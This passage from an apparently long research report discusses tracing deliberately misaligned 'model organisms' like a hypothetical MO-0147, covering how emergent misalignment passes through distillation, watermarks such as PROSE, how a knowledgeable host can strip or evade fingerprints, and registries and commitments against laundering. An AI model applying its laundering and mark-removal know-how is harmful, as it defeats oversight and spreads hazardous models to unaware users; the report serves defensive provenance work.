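| On-policy distillation | Student | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full-distribution distillation | Teacher | 71.5% | 28% or 32% (the paper gives both) |

Even harmless-looking answers to ordinary prompts passed on most of the misalignment. Mathematics passed on much less, although each round of training used about six times as many examples. With on-policy distillation, the student became just as misaligned even when the researchers removed misaligned answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the samples.

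Another experiment separated the model that writes the text from the model that supplies the probabilities. A Qwen student whose teacher had learned bad medical tutoring gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time. When a different misaligned model wrote the text and the same teacher supplied the probabilities, the rate was 51.7%. When the two models swapped roles, it was 12.8%.

A registry therefore can't rely on a copy of the training text to identify the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the organism writes none of that text, so even a complete archive of the dataset might contain no trace of it. The entry has to name the model that supplied the probabilities. A partner with MO-0147's weights could use any of the three methods, while someone who can only read its answers can only fine-tune a model on text.

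Sharing a base may also matter less when the student learns from probabilities. Tang and colleagues passed a preference for bears through on-policy distillation in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the unrelated teacher than from one built on its own base. This transfer may be easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the student is trained on the probability the teacher assigns to the word "bear" even when the word never appears. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison in a related test, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-weight Pythia to a 410-million-weight one.

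The hazard rate on the teacher's label doesn't reliably predict the student's. Tang and colleagues trained a preference into teacher models using short documents. When they moved the relevant sentences from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher stayed about as biased, but the student learned substantially less of the preference. So the student needs its own test, and the registry should keep the teacher's training data as well as its measured rate.

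### Marks that a student can inherit

A mark can reach a student model only if it appears in the answers the student learns from. A mark that appears only in response to a secret question rarely reaches the student, because a person distilling the model wouldn't happen to ask that question.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, put such a mark into the structure of a model's concluding sentences. Their method, PROSE, works as follows:

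1. The owner chooses a subject, such as school mathematics, and writes four secret sentence patterns. One pattern links a calculation to its result, as in "The result comes to 42 after the values are added."
2. Another model answers 500 questions on the subject and ends each answer with one of the patterns. Software discards answers that don't fit well enough.
3. The owner fine-tunes the model on these answers and 500 ordinary ones, so that it uses the patterns only for the chosen subject.
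4. To check a suspect, the owner asks 100 new questions on the subject, and a language model judges how many conclusions fit a pattern.

The wording and numbers can vary, since only the relationships between the parts of the sentence count. Unmarked models produced no matches in 100 answers each, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.95%. For a false-match probability below one in 1,000, the owner therefore needs at least

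$$100\times0.0295+\sqrt{\tfrac{100}{2}\ln 1000}\approx 21.5$$

matches, or 22 in practice.

Sun and colleagues tested distillation with a marked Qwen model of 3 billion weights. They trained each student on 1,000 of the model's answers and varied how many came from mathematics questions. The student trained on 50 mathematics answers, or 5% of the data, produced 57 matches, and students trained on larger shares produced about 90. The test failed when the data included no mathematics answers, so a laboratory would have to choose a subject that people are likely to distill, which for MO-0147 would be code review.

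Five other marks failed at every share, from 0% to 80%. They were Instructional Fingerprint, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, CTCC and the statistical text mark by Gloaguen and colleagues, here applied to mathematics instead of French. The first four failed because they need special prompts or conversations. The fifth failure is more surprising, since that mark's pattern should appear in ordinary mathematics answers. The students had fewer than 50 training updates, which may have been too few to learn such a faint preference. Sun and colleagues configured the rival methods themselves, so the size of PROSE's advantage needs independent confirmation.

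PROSE did not obviously reduce quality. Across six tests, most with 100 questions, the average score rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the mathematics score rose from 56% to 65%. The small samples could account for some of this gain. A stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, wrote the marked answers, which may also have raised the scores and could have hidden a small loss from the mark itself. Using another model's answers would be a particular problem for an organism, because training on them could change the behavior under study.

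Antidistillation fingerprinting changes how the teacher chooses its words instead of changing its weights. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start with the same green-and-red text watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues built on. The usual version gives every green token the same boost. Theirs uses a second model, the proxy, as a stand-in for the unknown student and concentrates the boost on tokens the student is likely to learn from. If the proxy gives token $t$ the probability $q_t$, and all the green tokens together the probability $L$, the adjustment is

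$$q_t(1-L)\ \text{for a green token and}\ -q_tL\ \text{for a red one}$$

In this invented example, $L$ is 0.65:

| Next word | Proxy's probability | Color | Usual boost | New adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.50 | Green | 1 | 0.175 |
| then | 0.30 | Red | 0 | −0.195 |
| thus | 0.15 | Green | 1 | 0.053 |
| hence | 0.05 | Red | 0 | −0.033 |

The owner multiplies these values by a chosen strength. The new method barely boosts unlikely green words, so it produces fewer odd word choices for the same effect on the student.

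Xu and colleagues tested the new watermark with a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek teacher, a Qwen proxy, and Qwen and Llama students. On school mathematics, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, the new watermark gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the usual one. It also did better on dialogue and code, including when the student and proxy came from different families. Making the watermark stronger still reduces accuracy. In a test that mixed marked and unmarked answers, they chose strengths at which the teacher solved 52% of problems with the new watermark and 47% with the usual one. Both watermarks became harder to detect as the share of marked answers fell.

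A p-value of 0.01 is too weak when searching many models, and stronger evidence requires more queries. If half the tokens would be green by chance and a student chooses green 51% of the time, the paper's conservative test needs about 23,000 separate contexts to reach even 0.01.

The larger problem with antidistillation fingerprinting is that its mark exists only in text from the owner's server. A partner who has MO-0147's weights can run the model without the marking software. The method therefore suits a model organism that the laboratory keeps and lets others query, while PROSE could go into a copy that the laboratory shares. Neither paper tested on-policy distillation, where antidistillation fingerprinting would presumably fail because the teacher writes no text for the software to mark.

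### Four possible outcomes

No study seems to have measured both a mark and a planted hazard in the same distilled student. The best available examples come from separate experiments:

| | Mark passes | Mark does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard passes | No tested example. It might happen if MO-0147 carried a PROSE mark and someone distilled its code reviews | Filtered answers made the students of Askin and colleagues misaligned, and five ordinary marks failed in the distillation tests by Sun and colleagues. Nobody has tested the two together |
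| Hazard does not pass | PROSE passed to a student, but its teacher had no hazard to pass on. Nobody has tried this with an organism | Preferences for frogs and raccoons did not reach the students of Blank and colleagues, and PROSE did not reach a student trained without mathematics |

If the student model inherits both the mark and the hazard, the investigator uses the mark to find the organism's registry entry, and the entry to find the right trigger. If it inherits only the mark, the investigator runs some unnecessary tests. Inheriting only the hazard is the most dangerous case, because checks of the hash, fingerprint and mark all give the same results as they would for a harmless model. An investigator who relied on those results would clear a hazardous model.

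A behavioral test could still find the hazard, but someone would need a reason to try the right trigger. For a weakened version of MO-0147's behavior, a reasonable test takes about 280 code reviews. Tests of that size for 50 registered organisms would take 14,000 queries per suspect. A record that lists MO-0147 as the teacher would reduce this to 280.

### Records of teachers and training data

When nothing technical connects a student to its teacher, the remaining link is a record of the distillation. Madl reaches a similar conclusion about behaviors such as sycophancy. Every audit for them failed, which left controls on teachers and training data.

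The parent field already names the student's base, so the registry needs a separate field for teachers. Here is an invented entry for a student of MO-0147:

| Field | Entry for ST-0021 |
|---|---|
| Parent | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a hash for each weight file |
| Teacher | MO-0147, identified by its root hash |
| Method | LoRA fine-tuning on the teacher's text |
| Training data | 5,000 code reviews. The registrar holds a copy and its hash |
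| Filtering | Another model removed 410 reviews that had approved a flaw |
| Hazard test | Not yet run with MO-0147's trigger |

Until someone runs that test, ST-0021 should be labeled hazardous, as a fine-tune of MO-0147 would be. The filtering does not justify skipping the test. The parent field is still useful because it shows whether student and teacher share a base.

The dataset needs its own registry entry and hazard label. The 5,000 reviews could circulate long after everyone had deleted MO-0147, and a developer could train on them without knowing that the model had existed. The registrar should keep the text as well as its hash, to compare it with edited versions. Future tests might also extract more information from the text. Hadley and Gultepe found that, for one kind of teacher, the direction in which the data would push a model's activations correlated with the teacher's hidden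 preference. This correlation could eventually help auditors check a dataset before anyone trains on it.

Transfer agreements should cover a model's answers as well as its weights. The invented agreement with the university partner forbids passing on MO-0147 or any modified version, but it would allow the partner to publish a million code reviews written by MO-0147. The laboratory could require permission before anyone trains a model on the organism's answers or probabilities. It could also require a teacher entry for every resulting student. If outsiders can query the organism through a server, the access log should also record how many answers each user collects and whether the server returns probabilities.

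A student model can also be used as a teacher. If someone distilled ST-0021 into a third model, that model's entry would list ST-0021 as its teacher, and an investigator could follow the two teacher fields back to MO-0147. As with signed statements of derivation, a single missing entry would prevent the investigator from tracing the model this way.

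## Ordinary modification and deliberate disguise

A distilled student of MO-0147 may be missing from the registry because someone forgot to record it or because someone wanted to hide it. An investigator may not be able to tell which from the model alone. A person might quantize MO-0147 to fit it on a laptop or to stop its hash from matching the registry, and the two files could be identical. Benign drift is modification for ordinary reasons, and laundering is modification to hide where a model came from. The two differ in the person's knowledge, goals and budget.

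### Four people who might change a checkpoint

| Person | Knows | Wants | Can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student who fine-tunes an unlabeled copy of MO-0147 | Only that it reviews code | A better code reviewer | One rented processor for an evening |
| A hobbyist who merges it with a mathematics model | The names of the parents | A higher test score | A few minutes of computing |
| An insider who copies it out of the laboratory | That it is an organism, and perhaps that the copies carry marks | To pass it on without getting caught | Little money, but has authorized access |
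| A host who offers it through a server | How the identification scheme works, but not the laboratory's secrets | To keep the model useful and fail every check | Servers, staff and weeks of work |

The student and the hobbyist cause benign drift. They may well erase a secret prompt, but only by accident. The insider usually wants to hide their own identity more than the model's. If they post an exact copy, its hash will identify the model, and access logs or a partner's mark may show where the copy came from.

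The host is the hardest to deal with, and researchers differ on how much they assume the host knows. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes that the host may know a mark exists but not what it looks like. Sun and colleagues assume that the host knows the general design of their mark, PROSE, but not the secret sentence patterns. Russinovich and colleagues assume that the host knows the full method and may have several marked copies to compare. It is safer to assume that the host knows more, because researchers publish their designs and a laboratory can't easily replace a mark in copies it has already sent out.

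### Why surviving accidents is not enough

Many published survival rates measure how well a mark survives ordinary fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Even when accurate, these rates don't show how well the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

A simple checksum can catch most accidental changes and still miss a deliberate one. If a clerk records a payment of $1,200, the check digit is the last digit of the sum 1 + 2 + 0 + 0, or 3. Mistyping one digit changes the sum by between 1 and 9, so the check digit no longer matches. Even if a fault scrambles the whole number, the check will catch it about nine times in ten. But a forger who changes the amount to $9,400 will get past it every time, because 9 + 4 is 13 and the check digit is still 3. Testing the checksum with random errors would not have revealed this weakness, however many tests were run.

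SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness, but any change, however harmless, produces a different hash. A scheme for recognizing modified models has to tolerate some changes, and a launderer can look for harmful changes that it tolerates or small changes that it doesn't.

Because models have so many weights, a deliberately chosen change can affect an identifying mark far more than a random change of the same size. Suppose a mark depends on a single direction in the weights. A random change of length $s$ to a model with $n$ weights typically moves it about $s/\sqrt{n}$ in that direction, while a perfectly chosen change moves it the full $s$. For 14 billion weights, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 118,000, so the random change would have to be roughly 118,000 times as large to have the same effect. The ratio will differ in practice, because real marks are more complicated and fine-tuning isn't random. But a mark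 that survives a lot of fine-tuning could still be vulnerable to a small deliberate change.

### Results under deliberate attack

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten identification schemes against a host who has the weights and knows the published method but not the owner's random choices. In all ten, the owner checks the model by sending it questions. The schemes include Instructional Fingerprint, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus and MergePrint.

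In the researchers' summary of results, eight schemes failed on every question, one failed on 94% of them and one on 65%. The attacks reduced the model's average score on four standard tests by 0 to about 10%. The paper's abstract describes all ten schemes as completely bypassed, which overstates the results for the last two. More marks survived on some models, and more survived when the owner scored the answers more leniently.

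A scheme can fail on most questions, as in the 65% result, and still identify the model. That scheme, a statistical text mark from Gloaguen and colleagues, counts a question as successful if an unmarked model would do as well less than 1% of the time, so chance would not plausibly explain 35 successes in 100 questions. However, asking more questions also gives the host more chances to notice the test.

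These results are more credible because Nasery is also the lead author of the Perinucleus paper, so the team had no obvious interest in showing that all these schemes fail. But the experiments covered only chat models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, and no schemes that compare weights directly. The researchers also assumed that the host had no other model of equal quality, which is reasonable for a valuable commercial model but not for MO-0147, which is about as capable as the free Qwen3-14B. A host with an equally good model might defeat the schemes even more effectively than these results suggest.

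Russinovich and colleagues had claimed that Chain & Hash resists deliberate removal, but in their main tests they varied the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions and medical conversations, changes an honest user might also make. The two papers therefore conflict less than their abstracts suggest.

Newer schemes are designed to withstand a hostile host. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of the secret outside the model and accepts answers that are only approximately right. The paper reports success on all 12 models tested, against more than ten attacks. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently, and it would be unwise to rely on the scheme until another team has tried to defeat it.

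### Comparing weights when someone may have disguised them

An investigator who has the suspect's weights is in a better position. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, designed a test for whether two models began training from the same random weights. Its basic version has three steps:

1. The software measures how similar the two models' weights are.
2. It makes many copies of one model with the neurons in a different random order, and measures each copy's similarity to the other model.
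3. It calculates what share of the results are at least as high as the original one.

Before training, the order of the neurons is arbitrary. If the models are unrelated, the original order should therefore do no better than a shuffled one. With $T$ shuffled copies, of which $k$ score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{T+1}$$

If the original beats all 999 copies, $p$ is 0.001. A faster version gives much smaller values of $p$ without making all the copies. Zhu and colleagues used it on 21 models with the Llama 2 design and found every related pair. They also confirmed that the leaked Miqu model came from Llama 2 70B, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

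The guarantee against false matches requires assumptions about how the laboratory trained its own model, but none about the suspect model. The laboratory can therefore rely on a match without trusting whoever made the suspect model. There is no similar guarantee when the test finds no match, because someone can rearrange a model's weights so that the test fails to detect it.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for that situation. It first works out which parts of the two models correspond. The test detected related models after the disguises they tried, including some that evaded HuRef, and after they retrained whole layers from scratch. Its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like valid p-values, but they couldn't prove that this would always be the case. An investigator can run both tests, since the first has a firmer guarantee against false matches and the second is harder to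 evade.

Like SeedPrint, neither test can tell MO-0147 from other fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, so the investigator still has to compare weight differences.

### False accusations

A scheme can also fail by leading to a false accusation. Zhang and colleagues held Stemma to a strict false-alarm rate because a false claim about a model's origin can have serious legal and reputational consequences. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fingerprinting, also lists avoiding wrongful accusations as a basic requirement.

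Some false accusations are deliberate. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) describes three kinds of forgery. The forger can discover the owner's mark and claim it, add another mark to the model, or find an accidental pattern that looks like a mark. A company might use a forged mark to get a competitor's harmless model listed as dangerous. A partner who leaked MO-0147 might try to make the copy look like another partner's.

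Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that an accuser can prepare false evidence before the suspect model exists. They tested six schemes for identifying image models, and with a moderate cutoff their false claims succeeded against all six. In one test, they falsely claimed ownership of Amazon's face-analysis service using 100 images. The service gave the answers the claim required for 68.4% of them, above that scheme's strictest cutoff of 59%. Raising the cutoff makes false claims harder, but it also lets more real copies go undetected.

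Those results may not apply to language models, but language models have related problems. According to *SELF* (2025), an accuser can choose inputs that give two unrelated language models similar HuRef fingerprints. Similar behavior can also mislead when everyone is honest. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant.

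Claims made after the fact are also weak because whoever makes them can choose which matches to report. Someone who compares 500 features of two unrelated models, with a 1% chance of a match on each, should expect about five matches. If they publish only those five, the evidence will look overwhelming.

The Pangu dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to rule this out. Yoon and colleagues introduced their method in the same paper that accused Huawei, so readers couldn't tell whether they had chosen the measure before seeing its result. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports that commenters on Chinese forums also doubted whether the spread of the weights could establish descent. If the accusers had registered the measure, the cutoff and the comparison models in advance, they would have answered the objection about timing but not the doubt about the measure itself.

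### Registering a secret in advance

The usual protection against forged marks is to record the evidence before anyone needs it. In *DAWN* (2019), the owner publishes a record of the mark on a public board that dates every entry, and the earliest registered model counts as the original. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* proposes that a trusted third party hold the secret from the day of release, so people can treat an unregistered claim as forged.

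The laboratory could register MO-0147's secret prompts without revealing them:

1. Before sharing any copy, the laboratory combines the prompts, their answers, MO-0147's root hash and a long random number, and hashes the result.
2. It deposits this hash with a third party, which records the date.
3. When a suspect appears, the laboratory gives the third party the original information. The third party recomputes the hash, checks that it matches and puts the prompts to the suspect.

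This shows that the laboratory chose the prompts before the suspect appeared. The random number prevents someone who sees the deposited hash from using it to check guesses about the prompts.

A date alone can't stop the kind of false claim that Liu and colleagues prepared in advance. They recommend that the judge also try the prompts on independently trained models and reject the claim if those models pass. For MO-0147, the judge should include harmless fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B among the models tested. The judge can instead choose the prompts. In iSeal, a registration authority issues the secret and only a judge can run the test.

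Xiong and colleagues point out that a suspect that has seen a prompt and its answer can help others remove that mark. A laboratory should therefore register several sets of prompts, each with its own hash, and reveal only one set in each dispute.

If each partner's copy carries a different mark and the laboratory knows all the marks, the laboratory could leak a copy with one partner's mark in it, and that partner would have no way to prove that it was not the source. An accusation would be more credible if a third party created and held the marks.

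It isn't clear who the third party would be. *FIT-Print* (2025) acknowledges that no suitable institution exists for its scheme and suggests intellectual property offices or AI regulators. A public log such as Sigstore's could perhaps supply the date, but someone would still have to run the test in a dispute.

The order of the training data might provide similar evidence without an added mark. Language models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so Kuditipudi and colleagues check whether the probabilities a suspect model assigns to the examples rise with their position in the original training order. Because the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes, the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases.

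This could help with a problem specific to organisms. Another team that trained on MO-0147's data would probably use a different random order, so its model should not match, even if it had the same hazard. The laboratory would need to register a hash of its order in advance to show that it hadn't chosen a convenient one later. However, the tests used the long training runs of base models, and nobody seems to have tried the method with a few thousand fine-tuning examples.

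### What a match and a missing match prove

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model descends from MO-0147, and unrelated models pass the test once in 1,000 tries. A student's fine-tune would pass 90% of the time, but a copy disguised by a knowledgeable host would pass only 5% of the time. The chance of descent after the test depends on which of these people the investigator suspects:

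| Suspected modifier | Chance of descent after a match | Chance of descent after no match |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 99% | 1% |
| Host | 85% | 10% |

A match is strong evidence whether the model was modified in the ordinary way or deliberately disguised, provided nobody forged the match. A missing match makes a student's fine-tune very unlikely, but it barely reduces the suspicion that a host disguised the model. Since the investigator usually doesn't know who modified the model, the registry should record "no match found" with the tests used, rather than mark the model as cleared.

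Careless training can damage a model enough to hide its origin, so a missing match isn't evidence of laundering. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested about 700 suspect models, and the few descendants it missed had typically deteriorated in quality.

Different methods can also disagree, and the combination of results may suggest what happened:

| Result | Likely explanations | What to do next |
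|---|---|---|
| Weight differences match MO-0147's, but the secret prompts fail | Ordinary training or merging erased the mark, or someone removed it | Record the descent and test for the hazard |
| The secret prompts work, but the weights come from another base | Someone who knew the prompts trained them into another model | Find out who had the prompts |
| The exact test by Zhu and colleagues finds nothing, but their second test finds a match | Someone rearranged or restructured the weights | Ask the publisher what was changed and why |
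| The trigger works, but neither weights nor marks match | Another team used the same training data, or someone distilled MO-0147 | Warn users, but don't accuse a partner of leaking the weights |

The third result is the strongest sign of laundering, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons. But legitimate use of conversion or compression software can also rearrange weights, so the investigator should ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

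### Whether measures that can be defeated are worth having

Even if a determined host can defeat nearly all these marks, they still catch people who aren't trying to hide, and the usual argument for them is that such people cause most laboratory accidents. Nobody was hiding anything when Dugway shipped live anthrax or when the smallpox vials sat forgotten in a storage room. A label or an inventory can prevent or limit accidents like these.

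But these examples don't show how common accidents are compared with deliberate misuse. Rare deliberate acts can also do more harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, whereas no one is known to have fallen ill from the Dugway shipments.

The same uncertainty affects how much a registry can achieve. Suppose 100 copies of organisms go astray in a year, and the registry can trace 80% of the undisguised copies but only 5% of the disguised ones. It will trace about 73 copies if 90 are undisguised, but only about 13 if 10 are. Even in the first case, if each disguised copy does 20 times as much harm as an undisguised one, the 73 traced copies will account for only 28% of the total harm.

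There is some evidence that carelessness is common in AI. Most models on the Hugging Face Hub have no model card that names their parent model, and Featherless offered model organisms for general use. Several people who built on Miqu openly credited it. The developers of Llama3-V presented a copied model as their own but did little to disguise it.

We know of these cases only because someone noticed them, so the sample would miss any successful laundering. Most also involve ordinary models, which people may copy or hide for different reasons than they would model organisms. Nobody seems to have published a count of stray model organisms, or of how many went astray by accident. The claim that most cases will be accidents is therefore plausible for AI but unproven.

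An accident can also turn into laundering. A researcher who uploads MO-0147 by mistake may disguise or delete the evidence after realizing what happened. Laboratories can make this less likely by letting partners report mistakes without automatically losing access.

For today's weak model organisms, labels and fingerprints that take little effort to add seem worthwhile even if they catch only careless people, because few others have much reason to want these models. There is less reason to rely on them as organisms become more capable and disguising a copy's origin becomes more rewarding. For an organism that could do serious damage, a laboratory should assume that a skilled thief can remove the marks, and put most of its effort into restricting who can copy the weights.
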